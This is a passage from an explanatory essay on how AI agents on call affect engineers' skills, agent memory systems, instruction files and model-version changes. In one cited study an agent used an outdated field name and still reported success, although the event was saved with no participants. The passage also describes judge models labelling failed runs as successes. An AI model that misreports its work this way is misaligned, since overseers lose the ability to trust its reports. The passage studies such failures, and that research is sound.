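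Anthropic, where both researchers worked, gives average scores of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without. (The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own.

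This matters for operations, where the job is largely to find out why something has failed. If people learn to do this by getting stuck, they won't learn it from problems that an agent solves for them.

How people used the AI seemed to matter a lot. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI, and were nearly as fast as those who delegated everything. The groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have preferred to ask about concepts.

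Shen and Tamkin used a chat assistant and expected the loss to be greater with agents, which require less thought from the user. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested agents by having 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the code themselves.

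The students who used the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. But they did much worse on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, even though the agent had shown them each edit and summarized what it did. The final task was to extend their code without the agent. The agent group did slightly better, but only because it started with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

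With the agent, beginners submitted code as accurate as that of stronger programmers but understood it less well. This bears on the fifth step, in which nobody can judge the AI's work, because a manager who judges engineers by their results would have trouble telling who understands the system. The students did not know they would be asked questions, which makes the experiment more realistic. But it lasted an afternoon at most and used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, so it can't show what happens over years at a company.

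*Shadow Learning* (2019), a long-term field study by Matt Beane, describes how trainee surgeons learned robotic surgery at American teaching hospitals. In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs help, so trainees operate. With a robot, the senior surgeon can do nearly everything alone, so the trainees mostly watched. A minority became skilled anyway by specializing early, rehearsing with simulators and videos, and operating with less supervision than they were supposed to have.

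A surgeon controlled every movement of these robots, so they were not AI. Trainees lost chances to practice because the surgeon no longer needed their help. An AI agent that handles the easy alerts can also leave a junior engineer with less practice, even if nobody at the company decides to stop training people.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

People won't miss some of the skills they lose. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey that compared programming with and without AI, found that searching documentation and forums declined more than any other activity. A developer who gets the right answer from an AI in seconds has probably lost nothing valuable by skipping the search.

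Whether people still need a skill depends on what the company expects of them. Bainbridge's argument applies to systems where a person has to take over when the automation fails. Such cases become rarer as agents improve, and a company might reasonably accept that nobody can restart a database by hand if several independent agents can. But it can't hand over every decision so easily. Somebody still has to decide whether six minutes of slow service matters more than a backup, and people often learn what matters to customers by dealing with the consequences.

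AI can also spread expertise. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,172 customer support workers whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. With the assistant, workers two months into the job performed about as well as workers without it who had more than six months' experience.

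This comparison reflects both what the newcomers had learned and what the assistant was telling them at the time. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers kept some of their gains when the assistant was out of service, so the workers had apparently learned something. The most skilled workers got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. If the assistant's advice ultimately comes from what the best workers do, a company has a reason to make sure those workers keep practicing.

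Many programmers say they learn from AI. In a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, 36.9% described taking on work that had previously been beyond them (Choudhuri, 2026, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*). Respondents also described putting their tacit knowledge into words to guide the AI, which they might never have done for a colleague.

*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) found more mixed opinions. In its survey, 64.2% of respondents named skill degradation as a problem and the same share named reduced understanding of the code, yet some listed better understanding as a benefit. Of 20 people interviewed, 19 said they made sure they understood unfamiliar work before delegating it, most often by asking the AI to explain it. One had built a project with unfamiliar technology and could check what the project did but not its code. Neither survey tested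 people's understanding, so those who said they understood something may have been mistaken.

Companies lost knowledge long before AI, because people leave. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (2011), a study of ambulance companies, found that staff turnover had twice the effect of individuals' skills fading. Moon, Bergemann and colleagues (2023) found that turnover on an electronics manufacturer's assembly lines weakened relationships and knowledge sharing between coworkers. But Argote's group did not find that hiring and firing explained the shipyards' loss of knowledge, so the importance of turnover probably varies between industries.

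A company that automates its on-call work and keeps its experienced engineers may thus lose less knowledge at first than one with high turnover and no AI. In the depreciation model, though, turnover reduces λ and an agent reduces q. When an engineer leaves, her replacement normally rebuilds some of what she knew by answering alerts. If an agent answers them, the replacement has much less to learn from, so turnover is likely to do more lasting damage at a company that uses agents.

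### Individual skill and organizational learning

The experiments on doctors and programmers measured what individuals could do. The evidence is much weaker for the second and third steps, which concern what a group learns. In these steps, people stop noticing exceptions and stop telling each other about them.

Individual skill and organizational learning can change separately. An engineer who asks an AI about the backup software may learn as much as she would from a colleague, but no colleague finds out that she was confused, and nobody nearby overhears the answer. Every engineer could become more skilled this way while the team learned less about its own work. Conversely, individual engineers might forget how to restart a database while the company learns more than before, because someone now reads the agent's logs and tells the others about them.

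The survey that compared programming with and without AI gives some support to the idea that people share less with each other. Respondents said that with AI they talked problems through with peers less, received less feedback on their code and reviewed fewer of their colleagues' changes. They also said they lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do. They reported fixing bugs and solving hard problems independently about as often with AI as without it. The survey recorded people's impressions of their own habits and didn't measure what their teams knew.

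To measure that, researchers would have to follow whole teams for several years, some with agents on call and some without. They could switch the agents off for occasional drills and see how well each team copes. They could also ask everyone the same questions about the system, such as what happens to a backup when the database restarts. They should count how many people know each answer, because an average score could hide the fact that only one person knows it. Companies could begin cheaply by asking their own staff these questions, but they would need to do so before the agent takes over to have a baseline for comparison.

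## Whether memory kept for AI agents can take the place of people's knowledge

If engineers stop learning from alerts, the agent that answers them might learn instead. The harness can save notes after each task and add them to the model's input in later sessions. A company might then ask whether its engineers still need to know how the backups behave.

### How agents learn from their own work

The usual cycle has five steps, which might look like this in the database example:

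1. The agent finishes a task. The database was slow, and it recovered after a six-minute wait and a restart.
2. A language model reads the record and judges whether the task succeeded.
3. The model extracts a lesson, such as "let a running backup finish before restarting a database."
4. The harness stores the lesson.
5. When a similar alert arrives, the harness finds the lesson and adds it to the agent's instructions.

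This resembles an automated version of Safety-II, since the agent can learn from ordinary successes that no person would review. But the third step has the same weakness as any other reading of a log. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* that a run is labelled only as a success or a failure, and that label doesn't show which of its many actions mattered. A wrong guess about why the agent waited would then become an instruction for later nights.

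*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, AWM, that learns only from runs the judging model rates as successful. It turns these runs into general workflows, for example by replacing "dry cat food" with a placeholder for any product. Workflows can build on each other. An agent that had learned to find a place on a map by name reused those steps in a workflow for looking up the place's zip code. On WebArena, GPT-4 with AWM completed 35.5% of tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent without human-written workflows and 33.0% for an agent with 14 workflows written by experts.

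In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had agents use lessons from failures as well as successes. After each run, a model writes up to three short lessons about why the run worked or how to prevent the failure. On a new task, the agent by default receives the lessons from the most similar past task. This raised success on WebArena by 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points for three models. On the shopping tasks, one model succeeded 46.5% of the time with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from successes and failures. The soldiers in Ellis and Davidi's navigation study also improved more when they reviewed both.

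### Smaller gains with newer models

In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) tested both systems with newer models. Memory makes the model process more text, so they let an agent without memory process a similar amount by taking 15 steps per task instead of 10. The table shows their results alongside those of other studies. The rows differ in tasks and settings, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

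| Test | No memory | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, GPT-4 (Wang and colleagues) | 23.5% | 35.5% | not tested |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash (Ouyang and colleagues) | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| WebArena, Gemini 3 Flash (Hajimiri and colleagues) | 44.8% | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Eight sets of tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Lee and colleagues) | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.7 |

The extra steps don't fully explain the third row. With only 10 steps, the agent without memory still averaged about 41%. *Memory Tax* (2026) found that memory's effect depends on the task. ReasoningBank raised the score on simulated household tasks from 52.2 to 62.7 but lowered it on online shopping from 45.9 to 34.3, and used three to four times as many tokens in both. The maps that Cho and colleagues built from traces also summarize how agents usually work, and they helped a model predict an agent's next step better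 than AWM's workflows did on all eight datasets compared.

Hajimiri and colleagues suggest that newer models already have many of the planning and navigation skills that older models needed workflows for. They also note that their tasks are mostly self-contained, so memory could help little.

Memory should be worth more when an agent can't find the information anywhere else. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested this with small artificial services whose documentation was incomplete. The documentation might state that a task's priority is a number from 1 to 4 without explaining whether 1 or 4 is highest. Six models succeeded 63% of the time without experience, and every time after an earlier task in which the user had explained the numbers. What an engineer knows about her company's backup software is similarly local.

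### Instructions that people write for agents

People can also write the agent's memory themselves. Many software projects now include a file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that a coding agent reads at the start of each session. A skill is a package of instructions that an agent loads when it needs to do a particular kind of job. Writing these files can make people put tacit knowledge into words, because an agent can't pick it up by sitting next to a colleague.

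*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 projects. The files most often covered how to test the software (75.9%), implementation details (70.8%) and architecture (68.1%). Only 14.8% covered security. The files were hard to read, and developers updated them often, mostly by adding text.

The evidence that such files help is weak. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, which could be due to chance. Files written by a model lowered it slightly, which could also be due to chance, and raised costs by more than 20%. The agents did follow the instructions, which led them to explore and test more.

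*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect from context files in 288 runs with two agents, although the study could only rule out effects larger than 10 to 15 percentage points. Most failures happened because the agents designed or connected the code badly, which more knowledge of the project would not have fixed.

Both studies judged the agents by whether their code passed tests. A warning never to restart the database during a product launch wouldn't help an agent pass a test, but it could matter a lot to an operations team. Gloaguen's group also found that agents did significantly better with the developers' files than with the model-written ones. This may be because a model that writes from the code mostly repeats what the agent could find for itself, while developers know things that aren't in the code.

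### How stored lessons go wrong

These files and lessons have advantages over people for storing knowledge. They are explicit and searchable, every agent can receive a new entry at once, and they aren't lost when an employee leaves. They can also make a long history easier to use. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) tests whether memory gives an agent the knowledge of an experienced colleague, including the pitfalls of a particular environment. A simple search of past runs scored 42.8% on the smaller version of the test, and adding notes about the runs raised the score to 51.0%.

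The lessons can be wrong from the start because the model misjudged the outcome. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Hajimiri and colleagues found that about half the time AWM created a workflow, it did so after a failed run. More than half of the runs ReasoningBank labeled successes had also failed. The judging model is given what the agent wrote and perhaps the final page, but not the earlier pages the agent visited, so it can't always tell whether the agent did the work.

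Ouyang and colleagues measured their judge's accuracy at 72.7% and argue that such errors do little harm. When they simulated judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time, success rates hardly changed. But the simulated errors were random, and a real judge may repeatedly make the same mistake on the same kind of task. The judge also assesses each run immediately, so it can miss damage that appears later. For example, if a restart ruins a backup, the database may look healthy that night, and nobody will discover the damage until they need the backup.

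A lesson can also be true but leave out the conditions that limit it. One AWM workflow for summarizing a customer's orders was to open the account page, open the order history and send a summary. It didn't cover histories that continue on further pages, or how to calculate the total. Another system in the same study stores lessons as code. One of its functions, for requesting a refund, always gave the reason "It broke after just three days of use," whatever had happened.

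Lee and colleagues examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model compared the failed runs with successful ones and traced 52% of the failures to a stored lesson that the agent had followed:

| Problem | Share of the 355 failures |
|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 20% |
| The lesson didn't apply to this task | 12% |
| The agent misused a valid lesson | 13% |
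| The agent overlooked a better lesson | 8% |

The other 48% had no apparent link to memory, and agents do sometimes fail by chance on tasks they have solved before.

Making lessons more general doesn't solve this. ReasoningBank's instructions tell the model not to mention specific websites, so that lessons transfer to new tasks. An on-call agent that followed a similar rule might store "check for running jobs before a restart" and leave out how this company's backup software behaves, which a new engineer most needs to know.

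Correct lessons can become outdated. After Xu and colleagues silently changed what a value meant, agents with experience of the old version succeeded only 23% of the time, compared with 63% for agents with no experience. Experienced agents rarely checked the documentation. In one case, a calendar service had renamed the field "attendees" to "guests." The agent could see the new name but used the old one, then reported success although the service had saved the event without any participants. Success also fell with more experience, from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten in tests with complete documentation.

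Labeling a memory file with the service's version helped only a little. Making agents check the saved result after each change was more reliable. It raised success from 23% to 69% when the documentation was incomplete, but required more than three times as many model calls as working from valid experience. Even this check wouldn't reveal an outdated lesson about backups. If the company buys backup software that resumes after a restart, the agent may keep waiting every night, whereas a person who had forgotten the old rule would not. The database will still recover each time, so the model will keep recording successes.

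### Turning repeated runs into fixed workflows

Some systems go further and try to remove most of the agent's decisions once it has done a task several times. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) describes one that turns repeated runs into mostly fixed workflows. It removes retries, exploration and lookups whose results the agent didn't use. It fixes the order of two steps only if the second uses a value that must have come from the first. A language model still makes the decisions that the runs don't settle.

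In one test, three runs of requesting money through the payment app Venmo contained 34 calls to the software, and the workflow needed 11. To test it on unfamiliar cases, the researchers repeatedly limited the workflow to what two of the runs had shown and tried it on the third. It passed 15 of 21 checks. All the failures came from one case, in which the recipient wasn't in the user's Venmo friends list. The original agent had looked in the phone's contacts, a step missing from the other two runs. The workflow safely stopped without requesting any money.

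The system refused to produce a workflow for a second task, involving a music playlist, because the logs didn't show whether the agent was supposed to add or remove songs. These results are encouraging but cover only two tasks. The researchers carried out the Venmo workflow partly by hand, so they can't yet show how often the method would work.

Removing retries and exploration is a problem for Safety-II because they can be adjustments. In the database trace, the restart used only the database's name, which was already in the alert. The system might therefore remove the status check as an unnecessary lookup, unless it recognized that a decision depended on the check. The finished workflow would then restart the database immediately, as the runbook already prescribed.

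A fixed workflow also leaves less to study afterward, because every run follows nearly the same path. It may cope less well with change, too. El Yadouni and Li acknowledge that an agent that looks up how a tool works can notice when the tool has changed, whereas a workflow without this lookup may silently do the wrong thing.

A company could reduce these losses by keeping the original logs and occasionally letting the agent work without the workflow, much as Bainbridge wanted operators to run a plant by hand for part of each shift. It could also ask people about the decisions that the system leaves open. An engineer may know when it is safe to look for a recipient in the phone's contacts, even if this can't be learned from the logs.

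### Reviewing the agent's lessons with people

Most stored lessons are in plain language, so engineers could read them, but there may be far too many to read. In tests by Hajimiri's group, ReasoningBank produced 518 lessons from 187 shopping tasks. An agent that handles thousands of alerts a day would produce more than a team could read.

A team could instead review a small sample of lessons with the people who know the work, choosing the ones agents use most often and any that contradict each other. For each lesson, the team could ask the what-if questions from the critical decision method, such as when following the lesson would be a mistake. An engineer who knows that backups resume after a restart would object to the lesson about waiting. The agent would get a better instruction, and her colleagues would learn something she had never written down.

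Reviewers would also need to see where each lesson came from. Lee and colleagues' system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to the full record of the run and to an account of why the run succeeded or failed. Agents that could follow these links averaged 90.2 across the eight sets of tasks, compared with 87.0 for agents that had only the lessons. Agents did the checking in that experiment, so the result doesn't show that people would find the errors.

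The experiments on AWM, ReasoningBank and WikiTrace measured how well agents completed tasks, not what people learned from the stored lessons. A company could test whether reviewing the lessons helps people learn by having some teams review them briefly each week while other teams leave them to the agents. After a few months, it could show engineers from both groups a mix of correct, incomplete and outdated lessons about their own systems and ask which ones they would let an agent follow.

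## What happens to knowledge of a model's quirks when the model changes

To decide which lessons an agent should follow, an engineer has to know both the work and the agent. For example, she may have learned that the agent handles slow databases well but overlooks full disks unless the instructions mention them. People who instruct, check and correct agents learn a lot of this, and a researcher can still interview them about it. But what they learn is about one model, and most models stay in service for no more than a year or two.

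### How people learn where a model errs

*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) studied developers who supervise coding agents, using methods that Safety-II researchers would recognize. The researchers watched 19 developers think aloud while working for up to about 40 minutes, then asked each to draw a diagram of how they supervise. They also analyzed 102 online forum discussions.

Developers learned a lot from reviewing finished work. A plan always leaves gaps, and one developer explained that the agent's guesses about how to fill them became visible only in the result. Another read the agent's reasoning to learn how to instruct it better next time. Many then turned these lessons into instruction files or automatic checks, and one kept a file of every mistake the agent made. These accounts come from discussions selected because they contained the most about supervision, so the average developer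 is probably less systematic.

People in other jobs learn in similar ways. The regular users interviewed for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) rephrased requests, split them into smaller pieces and compared several models' answers. One had stopped using models to find research papers because the models kept inventing papers. Most of the 18 data visualization practitioners in *Vibe Analysis* (2026) did not fully trust the models they used. The 192 participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) often verified answers that mattered to them and typically accepted the rest without checking, relying partly on intuition.

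Learning a model's quirks depends on feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people gradually learned how far to believe an AI's stated confidence, but they found out immediately whether each answer was right. An engineer who approves an agent's plan may wait weeks to find out whether the plan was right.

Some of what people believe about a model may also be superstition. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analyzed about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 2023 and 2024. Users settled into a way of phrasing requests within three to five sessions, so most can't have compared many alternatives. An engineer may believe a phrase helps only because it was in her instructions the first time things went well. Her team can check by rerunning some past tasks without it.

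### How a better model can make a team worse

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to the hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she accepts advice she should question.

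They measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

Compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right

Suppose a team tries both models on 100 cases:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

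Compatibility is 72/80, or 0.90. Suppose an engineer had learned which 20 cases the old model got wrong. She handled those herself and accepted the model's answer on the other 80, so no errors got through. If she keeps the same habits after the update, eight errors get through, although the new model makes half as many errors as the old one. She also does by hand 18 cases that the new model would have got right.

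Even with a compatibility score of 0.90, knowing where the old model failed no longer helps her predict where the new one will. The new model is right on 90% of the cases the old one got right (72 of 80) and also on 90% of those it got wrong (18 of 20). A compatibility score shows that such knowledge carries over only if the score is higher than the new model's overall accuracy.

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect with a game in which paid online workers sorted objects with an AI assistant. The assistant was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a hidden pattern, such as always being wrong about blue squares. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also solve a case themselves, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

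At these rates, the engineer would earn $3.20 on the 100 cases with the old model. With the new model, she would earn $1.60 if she kept her old habits, $2.00 if she forgot everything she knew and accepted every answer, and $3.60 if she learned its errors as thoroughly as she had learned the old model's.

Halfway through the 150 rounds of the real game, an update raised the assistant's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better if the update introduced no new errors. If it moved the errors to new places, they did worse than with no update, because they had to learn the pattern again. Real models' errors rarely follow such a simple rule, so people probably know them less well to begin with, but people would also take longer to learn the new ones.

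### Measured changes between versions

Recent studies show how much current models change from one version to the next. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive versions of several models grade how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. They kept the instructions the same and counted a grade as right only if it matched a human's exactly. They report the share of all grades that went from right to wrong, which gives these approximate scores for one set of instructions:

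| Update | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 49% | 49% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 53% | 58% | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23% | 39% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 58% | 37% | 0.52 |

In every row, compatibility is higher than the new accuracy, so some knowledge of where the old model was right carries over, presumably in part because some passages are easy for any model. The Flash Lite update improved overall accuracy, but the new model misgraded about one in nine of the passages the old model had graded correctly.

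Knowledge of which wording works can also become outdated. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4o Mini was right 55.8% of the time with direct instructions and 39.0% with a method that broke each judgment into a list of questions. GPT-5 Mini was right 35.6% of the time with direct instructions and 45.1% with the list of questions. Anyone who had learned to prefer direct instructions with GPT-4o Mini would have been using the worse method after the update to GPT-5 Mini.

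In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe testing newer models at their company, Tursio, whose product turns questions into database queries. The product's instructions passed every test with GPT-4-32k, the model they were written for, but only 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally. When asked how a figure had changed "over time," for example, it might fail to put the results in order. After the company rewrote the instructions to state what the old ones had left implicit, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

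Another reason this case would interest a Safety-II researcher is that the instructions had been incomplete from the start and the old model had quietly filled the gaps. The company learned exactly what the old model had been adding only when newer models left it out.

Agents can also get worse after a model update. *AgentSPEX* (2026) reports that two coding agents scored lower on SWE-bench Verified when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5. One fell from 76.8% to 75.6%, which may be chance, and the other from 78.0% to 71.2%. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a similar result from another benchmark, where a stronger model slightly improved a general-purpose agent but made several specialized ones worse. A team that has carefully fitted its harness to one model's quirks may therefore have more to lose from an update.

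A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes faults in Anthropic's service that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025, including routing errors on up to 16% of requests. It also cites a well-known early study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, largely because the later version put formatting marks around the code. A person could easily have deleted the marks, but software that ran the code automatically would have failed.

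### Retirement and staff turnover

A company usually can't keep a model it likes for long. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It announced on September 30, 2026, that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on November 30, about 14 months after the model's release. Opus 4.5 follows on January 22, 2027. Requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its main models, three months for specialized versions, and sometimes about two weeks for previews. GPT-5 and o3 are due to shut down on December 11, 2026.

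The team can also rerun the night of the six-minute wait, to see what the agent was responding to, only while the provider still offers the model. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models. It has committed to preserving the models and hopes to make them available again someday, but it gives no date.

Companies also lose knowledge when employees leave, but employees rarely all leave at once. Those who stay know how the work is done, and someone who is leaving can often spend a few weeks with their successor. A model update can replace every copy of the agent overnight. The people who supervise the agent are still there, but some of what they know is about the old model.

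People can also easily tell when a colleague is new, but an updated agent may post in the same chat channel under the same name. Zhu and colleagues found that 246 users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to vary their phrasing again, but those users had chosen to switch. People who don't know about an update have no reason to experiment. According to research summarized in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), users often keep trusting an AI system after an update has made it worse. Telling them about the update can help restore trust after a failure, but they still won't know which answers to check.

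A model update can be easier to handle than a resignation in one respect, because a team can give the old and new models the same task during the notice period and compare the results. Companies rarely do this with an employee and her replacement.

The new model may also inherit some of the old one's habits. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), models that took over another model's session history began to reason more like that model on shopping and travel-planning tasks. A small model that inherited the history of a much stronger one scored about 35 percentage points higher than when it handled every session itself. A history can presumably also pass on bad habits, so a team should test the new model with the notes and records it will actually use. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) also recommends keeping the original records behind the notes, so that a later model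 can check the notes and rebuild them if necessary.

### Pinned versions, tests and trials

Developers could make updates more compatible. Bansal and colleagues propose adding a penalty during training for errors on cases that the old model got right:

Total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty for new errors

A larger λ makes the new model keep more of the old one's correct answers, but eventually lowers its overall accuracy. In the tests, developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy. But a company that rents its model can't retrain it this way, so it needs other remedies.

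A company can pin a model by specifying an exact version instead of accepting the newest. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends pinning the version in industrial systems and logging it with every decision. Without that log, a team can't tell whether a change in the agent's habits began with an update. Pinning lets the team choose when to switch, but only until the provider retires the model, and it doesn't prevent faults in the provider's service. A company that runs an open-weight model itself can keep it indefinitely, though it misses out on better ones.

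**Testing on past work.** A team can run the new model on saved cases before it switches. Tursio built a set of 110 questions from customers' real queries, including some its system had previously got wrong. Teams naturally save failures, as the developer with the file of mistakes did. But in the 100-case example, all eight dangerous errors were in cases the old model had handled well, where the engineer had stopped checking. Tests taken only from past failures would miss all eight, so the team also needs a sample of ordinary successes.

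The sample has to be fairly large. If the new model fails on 1% of the cases that used to go well, the team needs to test about 300 of those cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). The team should also run each case several times, because a model's answers vary. How many runs are enough and how much change a team should tolerate is an open problem, according to Chishti and colleagues.

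The team should keep its tests in its own files. OpenAI scheduled a November 30, 2026 shutdown of its tools for storing instructions and running evaluations, so companies that relied on them had to move their tests as well as change models.

**Running both models for a trial period.** If both models work on the same cases, people can concentrate on the ones where the models disagree. In the 100-case example, one model is right and the other wrong in 26 cases, so the engineer could find all eight new errors without going through all 100. She would also start to learn the new model's habits before depending on it. She would miss any case where both models gave the same wrong answer, and 60 days is too short to see the kind of alert that comes once a year. For those, the team would have to replay old incidents.

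Keeping the old model only for the cases where the new one is likely to fail requires a way to predict those cases. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs, such as low confidence, in small open-weight models. The best sign depended on the task and the update. When they sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model, only one of three trials showed a clear net gain. In the other two, the old model's own mistakes roughly canceled out or outweighed the benefit.

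*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which an agent is suspended whenever its provider releases a new version, until it passes a fresh set of tests. Suspending an on-call agent would mean waking engineers again for a while, which is burdensome but would also give them practice.

### Facts about the task and facts about the model

The cheapest remedy is to write better notes. The instruction files that developers keep for their agents often mix facts about the project with corrections for one model's habits. After an update, nobody can tell which lines still matter. The database team could label each note with what it is about:

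| Note | What it is about | After a model update |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted backups resume by themselves | The company's software | Keep |
| Never restart the orders database during a product launch | The company's priorities | Keep |
| The status tool often fails on the first attempt | The tools | Keep until the tools change |
| The agent overlooks full disks unless told to check them | The model | Test again |
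| The agent follows numbered steps better than paragraphs | The model | Test again |

A note about the model should include the model version, the date, and an example of the problem. The team can then run that example on the new model and delete the note if the problem has gone. Old corrections, like the long instructions for weak models that Rachleff and colleagues recalled, can do harm.

Some notes belong in two rows. For example, "Remind the agent twice to check for backups" combines a fact about the work (backups matter) with a fact about a model (it tended to ignore the first reminder). The person who wrote the note can easily separate the two, but her successor may not be able to.

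Knowledge of the harness should mostly still apply after the model changes. This includes the usual order of steps, if Cho and colleagues are right that the harness shapes this order more than the model does. But companies replace harnesses too. *Harness Resilience* (2026) points out that a harness can change its behavior or become unavailable, and recommends that teams have a fallback and a procedure for people to take over.

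When a model changes, the knowledge most likely to become outdated is where it errs, how to phrase instructions for it and how far to trust its confidence. An engineer's reasons for checking something therefore matter as much as the habit itself. If she checks for full disks because the old model overlooked them, she may be able to stop after the update. She should still check that a usable backup exists before she approves a risky change, because losing the data would be a disaster whichever model is on call.
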